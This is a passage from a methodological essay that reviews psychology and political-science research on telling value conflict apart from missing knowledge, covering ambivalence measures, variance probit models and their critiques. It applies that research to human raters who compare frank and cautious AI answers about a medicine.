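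Two experiments with students at the University of Zurich compared taboo, tragic and routine choices. In the taboo scenario, the president of a flood-damaged village had to choose between flood protection and a facelift for the village square. In the tragic scenario, flood protection meant giving up a training project for unemployed teenagers. The routine scenario offered a job with a higher salary or one with more holidays. In the first experiment, 84 students read one scenario of each type, and the analysis covered 83 of them. In the second, 130 students read two scenarios each. They considered the options one at a time and rated how sacred each was before learning that they would have to choose, so the choice could not affect those ratings. Data transfer failures reduced the 260 responses to 223.

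| Average rating | Tragic | Taboo | Routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: difficulty (1 to 7) | 5.25 | 2.34 | 2.89 |
| Experiment 1: negative emotion (1 to 7) | 4.75 | 3.28 | 2.90 |
| Experiment 2: difficulty (1 to 7) | 4.64 | 3.11 | 3.77 |
| Experiment 2: negative emotion (1 to 5) | 2.74 | 2.07 | 1.86 |

Tragic choices were the hardest and most upsetting in both experiments. Taboo choices were easier than routine ones, even though students in the first experiment found them slightly more upsetting (this difference in emotion was not significant in the second). People seem to decide quickly when one side involves a sacred value, even if they dislike having to consider the trade-off. Negative emotion alone is therefore a poor sign of difficulty.

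Great difficulty combined with strong negative emotion looks like a more promising sign of value conflict, but it would miss many cases. The job offers also set two things people value against each other, but produced the weakest emotions of all. The combination might identify a rater torn between candour and someone's safety, but miss one torn between a thorough answer and a concise one.

It could also pick out the wrong people. A rater who doesn't know whether stopping a medicine is dangerous may find the comparison both hard and upsetting, because a wrong answer could hurt someone. The experiments didn't test this case, because no scenario left out a fact that someone's safety depended on. The analysis also didn't adjust for how strongly students preferred one option, so tragic choices may have felt harder partly because the options were more evenly matched. The difficulty scores were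 the students' own ratings, and nobody timed the choices. In the second experiment, students also rated their ambivalence as part of the difficulty scale, so the scale partly measured conflict directly.

*Taboo or tragic* (2008) makes the related prediction that people will feel more moral conflict and less confidence when every option violates a moral principle than when one option offers a way out. Duc, Hanselmann and colleagues (2013), in *Sacred values*, extended the comparison of the three trade-off types to brain imaging. Bodily signs of conflict may be less dependable than people's own reports. Krosch, Figner and Weber (2012), in *Choice processes and their post-decisional consequences in morally conflicting decisions*, gave people realistic moral choices and asked how they were deciding. Those who used several ways of deciding that pointed to opposite choices reported more difficulty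 and more worry afterwards, but this was related to greater physical arousal only in some cases.

### Opposing attributes

It is hard to change the conflict in a moral scenario without changing something else. Experimenters have more control with consumer products, because they can describe each option by a few attributes and alter them separately. Fischer, Luce and Jia (2000), in *Attribute conflict and preference uncertainty*, asked people to evaluate options one at a time. When an option was good in some respects and bad in others, people took longer to judge it and their judgments contained more error. Very high or very low attribute values made judgments faster and reduced error. Options that took longer to judge also tended to have more error.

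Luce, Jia and Fischer (2003), in *How Much Do You Like it?*, found that conflict had a similar effect on people's stated uncertainty. The earlier research had measured error by how much ratings changed when people judged an item again. In this study, people also put a range around each rating to show how unsure they were of it.

Fischer and colleagues connect the extra error to a model in which the weights people give to attributes vary randomly from one occasion to the next. A simplified version shows why conflict matters even if an option's average quality stays the same. Suppose a rater scores an AI answer f for frankness and s for safety, and values it at

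U = w × f + (1 − w) × s

where w is the weight on frankness. If w varies with a standard deviation of 0.1, the rater's overall judgment varies with a standard deviation of 0.1 × |f − s|. An answer that scores 50 on both gets the same rating every time. One that scores 90 for frankness and 10 for safety has the same average rating if w averages one half, but that rating varies with a standard deviation of 8.

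Missing knowledge can produce the same amount of variation. Suppose a rater always weights the two attributes equally but guesses at the safety score, and the guesses have a standard deviation of 16. The overall rating again has a standard deviation of 8. We can't identify the cause from one rating, but we might from many, because unsettled weights make ratings less consistent as the gap between the frankness and safety scores grows, whereas errors about safety need not depend on that gap. A researcher would need reliable scores for each attribute to use this difference, and a rater who lacks facts about the medicine can't supply one for safety.

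The basic comparison between mixed and uniform options also confounds conflict with overall value. An option with two excellent attributes has no internal conflict, but it is also excellent overall, and either fact could explain a quick judgment. A fair test would compare a mixed option with one of the same overall value that is middling on both attributes.

Scholten and Sherman (2006), in *Tradeoffs and Theory*, came closer to isolating conflict in choices between two options. They varied how much people had to give up while keeping the rate of exchange between the attributes almost constant. In one large trade-off, one phone had five hours of talk time and weighed 160 grams, and the other had two hours and weighed 70 grams. In a small one, the phones had two and a half hours and two hours of talk time, and weighed 85 and 70 grams. In both pairs, the extra talk time added weight at a rate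 of 30 grams per hour.

For someone who considers an hour worth exactly 30 grams, the two phones in each pair are equally good. For anyone else, the gap in overall value is six times as large in the large trade-off, provided each extra hour and gram counts the same. The large trade-off should then be easier if difficulty depends only on how close the phones are in overall value, but harder if people dislike giving up a lot of something they want. Scholten and Sherman thought both effects occur, because a large trade-off involves a bigger sacrifice but also a better argument for either choice.

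In their first experiment, 100 students made twelve such choices. Scholten and Sherman combined five measures into one conflict score: decision time, difficulty, lack of confidence, how equally the students liked the options and how equally they weighted the attributes. When the two attributes were about equally important, conflict was highest for medium-sized trade-offs. When one attribute was moderately more important, conflict rose with the size of the trade-off, which is hard to explain by closeness alone. When one attribute was much more important, conflict was lowest for medium-sized trade-offs. This last pattern contradicted the theory's prediction and narrowly missed statistical significance.

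The middle case is some of the better evidence that giving something up can make a choice hard even when the options aren't close. But the size of a conflict doesn't predict hesitation in a simple way. The finding that conflict can fall again when the trade-off is very large helps explain why some studies of snack choices, including Lee and Hare's, found faster decisions when the options had strongly opposing attributes. Those studies used pairs of options, whereas Fischer and colleagues asked for judgments of single options, where a strong advantage and a strong disadvantage give no reason to choose one thing over another.

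In their second experiment, Scholten and Sherman told some participants that they would have to justify their choices to others. As predicted, this made conflict rise less, or fall more, as trade-offs grew. Rating forms that ask for a written reason could have a similar effect, and raters might then hesitate less over a serious clash of values than over a minor one.

Decision time was a weak guide to the other signs of conflict. It correlated at 0.42 with a combination of the four ratings, so it accounted for about 18% of the variation in that combination. It also correlated at 0.35 with how long people took to fill in the rating scales. Much of the variation in decision time therefore seems to reflect how quickly a person does anything on a computer. A developer can reduce this problem by comparing each rater's times with that rater's average.

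### Waiting for a fact that would not matter

People who hesitate because they lack a fact should be keen to get it, but people also sometimes wait for facts that wouldn't change their choice. *Weighing waiting* (Duncan, Wengrovitz and colleagues, 2007) describes an earlier experiment by Bastardi and Shafir in which students considered a course that either a popular or a less popular professor would teach. Most preferred to wait until they knew which. Yet other students, who knew from the start that the less popular professor would teach it, overwhelmingly enrolled.

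Bastardi and Shafir thought that the uncertainty prevented people from seeing what they preferred. Tykocinski and Ruffle later suggested that people were waiting to become more confident, since many also delayed when they already knew the bad news. Duncan and colleagues tested these explanations with two stories, each in four versions, and gave each version to 40 students. In one story, students could enrol in a course, decline or decide the next day, and waiting was riskier if only one seat was left. In the other, they could pay to put a half-price CD player on hold while they found out whether a warranty covered a $90 repair to their amplifier. The percentages below show how many students chose to wait.

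| Situation | Fact unknown until tomorrow | Bad news already known |
|---|---|---|
| Course with six seats left | 48% | 32% |
| Course with one seat left | 0% | 21% |
| CD player, $5 to hold | 35% | 43% |
| CD player, $25 to hold | 3% | 27% |

When waiting was cheap or low-risk, lacking the fact made no statistically reliable difference to whether students wanted to wait. When waiting was costly or risky, almost all the students who lacked the fact decided at once, while about a quarter of those who knew the bad news still wanted to wait. A request for more time or information is therefore weak evidence that someone lacks a fact they need.

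Duncan and colleagues explain the surprising result by how close the options are in value. Suppose enrolling is better than declining by 10 points with the popular professor and by 1 point with the other. If each professor is equally likely, enrolling is better by 5.5 points on average. If the less popular professor is certain to teach, enrolling is better by only 1 point, so the student faces a close call.

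This makes it harder to identify missing knowledge by supplying the fact. Suppose a rater thinks the frank answer is much better if stopping the medicine is harmless, but only slightly better if stopping causes a few bad nights. She might choose quickly while she is unsure, then hesitate when she learns about the bad nights. An experimenter who saw her hesitate after receiving the fact might wrongly conclude that her values conflicted. It would help to tell some raters that stopping is harmless and others that it is dangerous, because if the fact matters, at least one group should find the choice easy.

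The experiments are limited as evidence about raters because the choices were hypothetical, nobody timed them, and the missing fact may have mattered to some participants. In a separate trial run, 89% of students said they would take the course with the less popular professor, so waiting made sense for the other 11%.

### Mixed feelings and too little to go on

Research on ambivalence offers a more direct way to find people who are torn. On an ordinary scale from "against" to "for", a person with strong feelings on both sides gets the same middle score as a person with none, so researchers ask about the two sides separately. In *Thinking and Caring About Cognitive Inconsistency*, Newby-Clark, McGregor and Zanna (2002) interviewed 198 students by telephone about capital punishment and abortion. For each issue, they asked how favourable the student's view was when considering only the favourable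 aspects, and how unfavourable it was when considering only the unfavourable ones.

Each answer received a score from 0 to 3. *Potential ambivalence* is the weaker score squared, divided by the stronger one. Someone who scores 3 on both sides gets 9/3 = 3, someone who scores 3 and 1 gets 1/3, and anyone who sees only one side gets 0. Newby-Clark and colleagues measured *felt ambivalence* separately, by asking people whether they had strong mixed emotions or felt torn.

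Potential and felt ambivalence were only loosely related, with a correlation of 0.18 for capital punishment and 0.39 for abortion. One reason seems to be that people don't always have both sides in mind. The interviewer's computer timed each answer, and the researchers scored how quickly the favourable and unfavourable views came to mind and how similar their speeds were. For capital punishment, potential ambivalence predicted felt ambivalence when both views came to mind quickly (a standardised coefficient of 0.32), but hardly at all when they didn't (0.04). For abortion, the figures were 0.55 and 0.19. In a later experiment, the researchers had people express their views repeatedly to make both sides easier to recall, and found the same pattern, most clearly among people who care about being consistent.

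A rater who says she isn't torn may therefore hold conflicting values that she hasn't considered together. A developer who relied on self-reports would miss this conflict, though her answers could still change when something reminded her of the other value.

Newby-Clark and colleagues describe a study by Bassili in which people with contradictory values about affirmative action were slower to give an overall opinion, especially if both values came to mind quickly. This suggests a more specific test, which would time a rater's answers to separate questions as well as her overall choice. A rater torn between two values might quickly say what is good and bad about a frank answer, and slow down only when asked which answer is better. A rater who lacks a relevant fact should already be slow when asked how dangerous the answer is. A rater comparing two long texts should be slow until she finds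 the sentence that differs. Bassili's result supports only the prediction about the torn rater, and even that rater might be slow on the separate questions if she had never thought about the subject.

The formula used to score ambivalence can also make it hard to distinguish from ignorance. *The Gradual Threshold Model of Ambivalence* (Priester and Petty, 1996) compares several formulas that use the number of reactions on a person's stronger side, D, and weaker side, C. One is C²/D, which Newby-Clark and colleagues also used, and another is (2C + 1)/(C + D + 2). These two formulas give a poorly informed person very different scores.

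| Reactions for and against | C²/D | (2C + 1)/(C + D + 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 for, 4 against | 4 | 0.90 |
| 1 for, 1 against | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1 for, none against | 0 | 0.33 |
| 25 for, none against | 0 | 0.04 |

By the second formula, someone who knows one good thing about a medicine and nothing bad scores as more ambivalent than someone who knows twenty-five good things. Priester and Petty note that some researchers would call this uncertainty, but reply that it could be genuine ambivalence if the person worries about drawbacks they haven't heard of. That makes sense as an account of how people feel, but a measure that includes such worries can't separate value conflict from missing knowledge.

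C²/D does better on these examples, but an uninformed rater could still get a high score. He might call frank instructions extremely helpful when asked to consider only their good side, and extremely harmful when asked to consider only their bad side, because they could kill someone. If he learned that stopping the medicine is harmless, he would no longer call the instructions harmful. Separate ratings show that he reacts strongly in both directions, but the experimenter still has to ask whether a fact would change either reaction.

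Some models of moral judgment now distinguish people who feel torn from people who have no basis for a response. In an earlier model from Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer's *Norm conflicts and morality* (2026), people skipped a dilemma only when neither moral rules nor consequences had determined their response. In the newer model, people also skip when they feel pulled in opposite directions by the two.

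### Testing the causes together

None of these experiments varies value conflict, missing information and reading load in a single design. *Dual processes and moral conflict* (Białek and De Neys, 2017), which reports three studies of moral dilemmas, comes closest to combining value conflict with mental effort.

In the first study, 261 people decided, for example, whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it would kill one person instead of five. In the versions without conflict, diverting it would kill five people to save one, so the rule against harming people and the number of lives saved both favoured doing nothing. While deciding, half the participants had to remember a simple pattern of dots, and half a complicated one that takes up working memory, the limited capacity for holding things in mind.

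Conflict lowered people's confidence and made the dilemmas feel harder to process. Across the studies, the memory task did not change these effects, even among people who refused to sacrifice anyone. Białek and De Neys conclude that people sense the clash between the two moral considerations without much deliberation. If so, a tired or distracted rater might still notice a value conflict, and low confidence could still be a useful sign of one. But remembering dots is different from searching a thousand words for the sentence that matters, and a rater can miss that sentence in a long text and never learn that there is a conflict.

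The dilemmas also have the problem that Krajbich and colleagues identified. Killing five people to save one is a bad option both because it involves killing and because more people die, so the versions without conflict are easier partly because one choice is much better. In mouse-tracking studies that Białek and De Neys describe, people's hand movements curved more towards the option they rejected when the considerations clashed. The curve shows that the rejected option attracted them, but a close call without moral conflict might also produce it.

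A design that avoided this problem would need eight versions of the medicine question. The values would either conflict or agree, the danger of stopping would be stated or left out, and the texts would be short or long. The hardest part would be making the preference equally strong whether the values conflict or agree. The torn rater's opposing considerations leave a drift of only 0.2 towards answer A, so the pair without conflict should make A slightly franker and slightly safer, with each consideration adding 0.1. If raters who knew the danger and read short texts still took longer over the conflicting pair, or felt more torn, the closeness of the preference could not explain the difference.

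## Opinion surveys: does more information make answers steadier?

Researchers at the University of Michigan asked the same Americans the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. The political scientist Philip Converse analysed the answers in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964). On a typical question, only about 65% of people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. Converse concluded that many people had no opinion and were answering almost at random. The idea of the non-attitude comes from this work.

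Converse's argument depended partly on timing. If people had been slowly changing their minds, more of them should have switched sides over four years than over two. On one question, about whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, the longer gap made hardly any difference. Converse could explain this by supposing that some people had fixed opinions and the rest picked a side at random each time. Suppose 30% have fixed opinions. Half of the other 70% will pick the same side twice by luck, so 65% of people will look consistent. That share is the same after two years or four, because two random answers match half the time however far apart they are.

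A rival explanation gives the same figure without assuming that anyone lacks an opinion. In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992), John Zaller and Stanley Feldman argued that most people hold opposing considerations on many issues and answer according to whichever come to mind. Suppose 77% of each person's considerations favour one side, and each interview brings one to mind at random. The chance that a person takes the same side twice is 0.77² + 0.23², which is again about 65%, however long the gap between interviews.

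Counting how often people reverse their answers can't separate those with no opinion from those with two opposed ones. Political scientists needed something that would affect the two groups differently, and their main candidate was information. If information separates the two groups among voters, a developer could give raters more facts and see whose answers become steadier.

### An equation for the variance

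Michael Alvarez and John Brehm proposed a test to tell uncertainty from ambivalence in *American Ambivalence Towards Abortion Policy* (1995). A person who is uncertain knows what she values but not which policy serves it, so her answers should become more predictable as she learns more, while those of a person whose values conflict should stay unpredictable however much she learns. *Are Americans Ambivalent Towards Racial Policies* (Alvarez and Brehm, 1997) defines ambivalence as the result of incommensurable choices, which additional information cannot alter. Their "uncertainty" is close to missing knowledge, and their "ambivalence" is close to value conflict.

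The test uses a probit model, a standard statistical tool for yes-or-no answers. It assumes that each person has a hidden leaning, made up of a predictable part and random noise, and says yes if the total is above zero. An ordinary probit model gives everyone the same amount of noise. Alvarez and Brehm let the noise differ between people, using a formula that Keele and Park (2006), in *Difficult Choices*, write as

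P(yes) = Φ( xβ / exp(zγ) )

Here x lists the factors that push a person towards yes or no, such as religion, and β gives the strength of each, so xβ is the predictable leaning. The list z contains factors that might make answers more or less predictable, γ gives their strength, and exp(zγ) is the standard deviation of the noise. The function Φ uses the normal curve to turn the ratio xβ/exp(zγ) into a probability.

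Suppose a person's predictable leaning is 1. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the person says yes with a probability of 84%. Doubling the noise lowers this to 69%, and doubling it again lowers it to 60%. A positive number in γ means that a variable makes answers noisier, and a negative one means that it steadies them. Alvarez and Brehm's original reasoning gives these predictions:

| Change in the person | If people are merely uncertain | If their values conflict |
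|---|---|---|
| More information | Less variance | No effect |
| Stronger support for both opposing values | No effect | More variance |

A survey usually records one answer per person to each question, so the model can estimate noise only from differences between people. Gainous (2008), in *Ambivalence about Social Welfare*, objects that ambivalence exists within an individual, but the method infers it from prediction errors across a group. In the variance equation, disagreement between people can therefore look like hesitation.

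### Seven questions about abortion

Alvarez and Brehm's abortion study used answers from about 1,300 people in the 1982 General Social Survey, a long-running national survey of American adults. The survey asked whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion in seven situations. Respondents widely agreed about three of them: a danger to her health, a pregnancy caused by rape, and a serious defect in the fetus. They disagreed more about the other four, in which the family is too poor for another child, a married woman wants no more children, a single woman does not want to marry the father, or the woman wants an abortion for any reason.

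To measure conflict, Alvarez and Brehm multiplied the number of reasons a person gave for abortion by the number the person gave against it. In the four contested situations, a larger product was associated with more variance. The coefficients were between 0.19 and 0.25, so each extra unit multiplied the standard deviation of the noise by 1.21 to 1.28. Someone with two reasons on each side has a product of 4, which by itself would multiply that standard deviation by about 2.1 to 2.7 compared with a product of zero.

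In the three easier situations, the coefficients ranged from −0.44 to −0.03, so having reasons on both sides didn't make answers less predictable. This makes sense if a danger to the woman's health outweighs a person's reasons against abortion. A rater might likewise value both frankness and caution, yet not hesitate when a user asks how to stop severe bleeding.

The product is a questionable measure of conflict, though, because someone who follows the debate closely could list three reasons on each side while firmly supporting one. Gainous raises this problem with an earlier method, in which Feldman and Zaller counted the conflicting thoughts people mentioned while answering. A long list of opposing reasons may show that a person is well informed, unsure which side to choose, or eager to impress the interviewer.

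The claim about information has weaker support than the claim about conflict. The information coefficients change sign across the seven situations, so people who considered themselves well informed were more predictable in some and less predictable in others. Keele and Park count a statistically significant effect of information in only two of the seven. That roughly matches the prediction that information has no effect for people with conflicting values.

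But a poor measure of information would produce the same result. The survey asked people how informed they were, and confident people may overstate what they know. An unreliable measure tends to make a real effect look smaller, which in this test makes uncertain people look ambivalent. Keele and Park showed this with simulated data, where they knew the correct answer. When they replaced one real cause of variance with a stand-in that correlated with it at 0.70, the two estimated effects on variance shrank by 42% and 60% on average. Few survey questions about knowledge are likely to correlate with actual knowledge more strongly than that.

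An earlier paper, *When Core Beliefs Collide* (Alvarez and Brehm, 1993), applied the method to the 1988 General Social Survey and, as with the 1982 survey, reported support for the idea of value conflict over abortion.

### Race, taxes and a changing prediction

The method does not always find ambivalence. Alvarez and Brehm tried to explain people's opinions on four racial policies with a set of core beliefs that included individualism, authoritarianism and "modern racism", a survey measure of indirect racial prejudice. Modern racism predicted people's choices best. Alvarez and Brehm attributed the remaining variability to uncertainty rather than ambivalence, although few subjects in American politics provoke more conflict. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that raters are torn whenever the topic is controversial.

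Alvarez and Brehm's work on the Internal Revenue Service, the American tax agency, shows how sensitive such conclusions can be to the analysis. They used a survey that the agency commissioned in 1987, just after a major tax reform, about eight aspects of its performance. In a conference paper, *Information and American Attitudes Toward Bureaucracy* (Alvarez and Brehm, 1996), they found that knowledge of the topic "sharply focuses" people's attitudes and that people's expectations of the agency did not contradict one another. In the published article, *Speaking in 2 Voices* (Alvarez and Brehm, 1998), they applied a closely related model to the same survey and found that knowledge of the topic did not make people's answers steadier, while general knowledge did so modestly.

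These two results would lead to different advice for a rating project. If knowledge of the topic steadies answers, a short briefing on the medicine should help raters. If only general knowledge steadies them, the project should recruit better-informed raters, because a briefing may achieve little.

Alvarez and Brehm also changed the prediction in the 1998 article, where they expected ambivalent people's answers to vary *more* if they lacked information about the agency. This is plausible, since a person can be torn and poorly informed at the same time. But information should then make answers steadier for both uncertain and ambivalent people, so researchers can no longer use its effect to tell the two apart. They have to rely only on the measure of conflicting expectations, which therefore needs to be accurate.

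The article also reported a third state, equivocation, among people who expected the agency to be both responsive and honest. The title suggests that these people speak in two voices. Gainous instead uses the word for someone trying not to make a bad impression on an interviewer. Raters could also equivocate in this sense. A rater who knows that a supervisor reviews her ratings may waver between the answer she prefers and the one she thinks the supervisor wants.

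In *Hard Choices, Easy Answers*, Alvarez and Brehm (2002) combined these ideas into a general theory of why survey answers vary. They treat abortion and euthanasia as cases of ambivalence, racial attitudes as a case of uncertainty, and equivocation as a separate category. They conclude that uncertainty is the most common of the three, and that people usually know what they value but aren't sure how to apply it to a policy. If the same is true of raters, more facts would help more often than clearer rules about which value comes first. But the book is about voters giving opinions on public policy, often with little preparation, whereas a rater has both answers in front of her and can sometimes look things up.

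### The same questions in Argentina

In December 2020, Argentina legalised abortion on request up to the fourteenth week of pregnancy. An online survey of 1,021 people in May and June 2022 asked about the same seven situations that Alvarez and Brehm had studied. Support for abortion was 85% when the woman's health was in danger, 85% in cases of rape and 79% for a fetal defect, but 43% when the woman was single and 44% for any reason.

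This survey measured values more directly than a count of reasons does. People rated from 0 to 3 how much they agreed that life begins at conception and that women have the right to decide over their own bodies. Multiplying the two answers gives a conflict score from 0 to 9. About 23% of people strongly agreed with both statements and scored 9. Someone who strongly agreed with one and strongly disagreed with the other scored 0.

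People with higher conflict scores gave less predictable answers when asked about abortion because of poverty, because the woman wanted no more children, or for any reason at all. People who said they were unlikely to change their opinion gave more predictable answers in all seven situations. The study concluded that the mechanism Alvarez and Brehm described in the United States also operates in Argentina.

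The results for information complicate this conclusion. People who said they were better informed tended to be more predictable, which under the original reasoning is a sign of uncertainty. The author had expected the reverse, because each new piece of information might change a person's view. These studies include predictions that information will have no effect on ambivalent people's answers, make them steadier, or make them more variable, so almost any result can fit some account of ambivalence.

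Some people may waver because they lack facts, and others because their values conflict. If each group makes up half the public, information will steady only the first, and the model's estimate will be an average that describes neither. The variance equation would need an interaction term between information and conflict to show whether information steadies people with low conflict scores more than people with high ones. The Argentine study did not include such a term, and neither did the abortion study, as Keele and Park describe its variables.

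The conflict score can also mislead, because some people agree with almost any statement an interviewer reads out, a habit survey researchers call acquiescence. They would score 9 without feeling any conflict, and their answers to other questions might be erratic because they weren't thinking hard about those either.

A mixture of yes and no answers can come from a settled rule, so it shouldn't be treated as a sign of ambivalence. In the Argentine survey, 36.4% of people supported legal abortion in every situation and 8.3% in none, which leaves about 55% who supported it in some. Many of them may believe, for example, that abortion should be legal only after rape or when the woman's health is at risk. A rater who prefers frank instructions for mild medicines and a referral to a doctor for dangerous ones is just as consistent.

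### Can yes-or-no answers reveal variance at all?

Keele and Park's most basic criticism is that the probability in Alvarez and Brehm's formula depends only on the ratio of the leaning to the noise. A leaning of 1 with noise of 2 gives a 69% chance of yes, and so does a leaning of 0.5 with noise of 1. The same data can therefore mean that people with conflicting values are noisier or that their leanings are weaker, and yes-or-no answers alone can't show which, however many are collected. The drift-diffusion model has a similar problem, since choices alone reveal only the product of drift and threshold.

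In practice, the variance model may misclassify a close call as a value conflict. Suppose people who value both fetal life and women's autonomy always have a mild leaning, while everyone else has a strong one. Their answers will be harder to predict even if their leanings fluctuate no more than other people's. The model will estimate a higher variance for them, because nothing else in it can account for how poorly a factor such as religion predicts their answers.

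Even if the formula is correct, the estimates can be misleading. Keele and Park generated a thousand data sets of a thousand people each, then fitted the same model that had produced them. The margins of error were too narrow. Intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 82% to 86% of the time, compared with 92% to 95% for an ordinary probit model on ordinary data. The variance model is therefore likely to produce too many "significant" effects.

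Small measurement errors distorted the estimates much more. In another simulation, Keele and Park replaced one variable in the leaning equation with a stand-in that correlated with it at 0.90, which is unusually good for a survey measure. Every estimated effect shrank by 61% to 70%, including the effects on variance, which the stand-in should not have changed. In the ordinary probit model, the same error shrank the estimates by 8% and 19%.

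Keele and Park gave their simulated people much larger differences in noise than those in the abortion data. Someone one standard deviation above average on both causes of variance had about twenty times the typical noise, whereas in the abortion study each extra unit of conflict raised noise by 21% to 28%. The exact biases may not apply to real surveys, but the problem with the ratio does, because it doesn't depend on the size of the differences.

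Keele and Park also recalculated the margins of error for the abortion data by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new samples from the original one, with replacement, and measuring how much the estimates vary between them. They then counted how many of the seven situations showed a significant effect of each variable on variance.

| Variable | Original analysis | After bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|
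| Number of reasons for | 3 | 2 |
| Number of reasons against | 7 | 4 |
| Reasons for × reasons against | 5 | 3 |
| Information | 2 | 2 |
| Firmness of opinion | 5 | 3 |
| Importance of the issue | 0 | 0 |

The central measure of value conflict was originally significant in five of the seven situations, but remained so in only three. Only four of the seven coefficients were positive, so in at least one of the original five, more conflict made answers more predictable, contrary to the theory. Bootstrapping corrects the margins of error but not the bias from poor measures, and it can't separate noise from weak leanings. The abortion study still offers some evidence of value conflict, but less than its influence on later research would suggest.

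Gainous found a contrary result in a 2004 telephone survey of 607 registered voters in Florida. He predicted each person's view on government services from party, income, values and other characteristics, then compared the prediction errors for people with above-average value conflict, meaning support for both individualism and equality, with the errors for everyone else. The errors varied less in the high-conflict group (variance 1.90) than in the other group (2.29), a statistically significant difference, although value conflict was expected to make people harder to predict. This test was simpler than Alvarez and Brehm's, because it split people into two groups and didn't examine the effect of information. But it shows that conflicting values don't always make answers less predictable, even though Fischer and colleagues found such a link when people judged products.

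One reason may be that some people have already decided which of their values comes first. As Gainous points out, someone who cares about both equality and self-reliance may always choose equality when the two clash, and so give steady answers despite holding opposing values. Studies that measured ambivalence directly also disagree about whether ambivalent attitudes change more over time.

Gainous also found that prediction errors had a correlation of only 0.13 with another measure of ambivalence, a score based on separate positive and negative ratings of welfare policies. That score was almost unrelated to whether people called themselves torn. Researchers using different measures could therefore classify quite different people as ambivalent, much as in the laboratory studies of potential and felt ambivalence.

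### What the test would require from raters

A developer running a rating project could avoid some of these problems, because they can decide what raters know and how they answer. To test the raters of the medicine question, the developer would first have to measure their values. Before the batch begins, the developer could ask raters how strongly they agree that adults are entitled to straight answers about their own treatment, and that a chatbot should not make it easier to skip a medical check. The form should also include opposite statements, to catch people who agree with everything, and a question about which value should take priority when the two conflict.

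Random assignment would avoid the need for unreliable measures of how informed people are. People who consider themselves well informed may differ from others in education, interest or confidence, any of which could steady their answers. A developer can instead give the facts about the medicine to a random half of the raters. Any difference between the halves, apart from chance, would then come from the briefing. McGraw, Hasecke and Conger (2003) used experiments to study judgments of political candidates, and treated ambivalence and uncertainty as separate states.

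The briefing will also change some raters' leanings. If a rater can only choose between A and B, her steadier answers could reflect either less noise or a stronger leaning. This ambiguity may not matter much for deciding whether she had lacked a fact, since either change shows that the fact affected her judgment. It does matter for deciding whether the remaining raters are torn or merely face a close call.

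A graded scale would help with that. Suppose two raters each choose A half the time over many similar comparisons. One always marks a slight preference, while the other swings between "A is much better" and "B is much better". Their ratings would look identical if reduced to wins and losses, but the full scale shows that only the second rater varies widely. Keele and Park likewise recommend against collapsing a graded measure into yes or no. In their simulations without measurement error, the graded-answer version of their model had nearly correct margins of error. It still gave badly biased results when a variable was poorly measured.

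A guessing rater's answers could vary as widely as a torn rater's, so the developer would still have to check whether the briefing makes answers steadier among raters whose stated values agree, but not among those whose values conflict. If it steadied both groups equally, that would suggest that both had lacked knowledge, or perhaps that the question was vague and the briefing clarified it.

Detecting such a difference takes many answers. Suppose raters have a known leaning of 1 and noise of 2, and the briefing halves the noise only for raters without a value conflict. Their chance of choosing the answer they lean towards rises from 69% to 84%. The developer would need about 1,100 independent answers in total, split equally among the briefed and unbriefed raters of both groups, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the groups at the usual 5% significance level. If the briefing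 cut the noise only from 1.25 to 1, the developer would need about 7,000 answers. That change in noise is about as large as the one made by one unit of conflict in the abortion study, and 7,000 is more than five times the number of people in that study.

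## Experiments that let people say they cannot decide

When raters must always choose, their answers give only indirect signs of hesitation. An experimenter can add an answer for people who would rather not choose, as McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) did in *Indecision Modeling* with a hypothetical medical decision. Participants read about two patients who needed the same available kidney. The descriptions included each patient's age, number of dependent children and drinking habits before the diagnosis. Some participants had to pick a patient, while others could also choose to flip a coin.

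### What the coin changes

In the first experiment, 62 online workers with the coin option and 60 without it judged the same 15 pairs. In the table, the "majority patient" in each pair is the one more people chose.

| | Majority patient | Other patient | Coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin allowed (930 answers) | 581 (62%) | 74 (8%) | 275 (30%) |
| Forced choice (900 answers) | 751 (83%) | 149 (17%) | – |

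If people flip the coin only when they are indifferent, a researcher could count each flip as half a vote for each patient. The majority patients would then get 77% of the vote, compared with 83% when people had to choose. Discarding the flips gives them 89%. Both results differed from 83% by a statistically significant amount, although the test treated all the answers as independent and each person gave fifteen.

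If the two groups were otherwise alike, and offering the coin changed only the answers of those who chose it, these figures suggest that about 71% of the coin-flippers would have picked the majority patient in a forced choice. Many of them therefore seem to have leaned toward one patient but chosen not to act on that preference.

On one pair, 54 of the 60 people who could not flip a coin chose the same patient. When the coin was available, 35 of 62 flipped it and only 22 chose that patient. The Bradley-Terry model would turn the forced vote into a score gap of 2.2, which looks like a clear preference. McElfresh and colleagues describe the same pattern for patients who differ by a single drink a week. Nearly everyone chose the lighter drinker when forced, but most preferred the coin when it was available. Raters could likewise vote almost unanimously for the slightly warmer of two replies,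 even though most would call the replies tied if given that option.

People may choose to flip a coin even when they could decide. Some may think it the fairest way to choose who gets the kidney, and others may not want to be responsible for the choice. Raters of AI answers have less reason for either concern, so they might use a "cannot decide" button much less than 30% of the time.

### Five accounts of indecision

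McElfresh and colleagues designed the second experiment to compare explanations. One group of 132 people each judged 40 random pairs with the coin available, and another 132 people judged pairs without it. The researchers left out the 26 people in the first group who never flipped the coin. They fitted each explanation to half of a person's answers and tested it on the other half.

Each account gives a score to three responses: S_A for choosing patient A, S_B for choosing patient B, and S_0 for the coin. The probability of the coin is

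P(coin) = e^(S_0) / (e^(S_0) + e^(S_A) + e^(S_B))

and the other two probabilities have the same form. This extends the Bradley-Terry model to three answers. The accounts differ in how they calculate the scores. In the table, u_A and u_B are the values a person places on the two patients, and λ is a number estimated for each person that makes the coin more or less attractive.

| People hesitate when the options are | Score for choosing A | Score for the coin |
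|---|---|---|
| Too close in value | u_A − u_B | λ |
| Too far apart in value | u_A − u_B | 2 × (size of the gap) − λ |
| Both bad | u_A | λ |
| Both good | u_A | 2 × (the lower value) − λ |
| Each better on different features | A's smallest advantage on any feature | λ |

Researchers who model preferences usually assume the first account. The second is its opposite, and McElfresh and colleagues included it mainly for completeness, since it is hard to see why anyone would hesitate when one patient is a much better choice.

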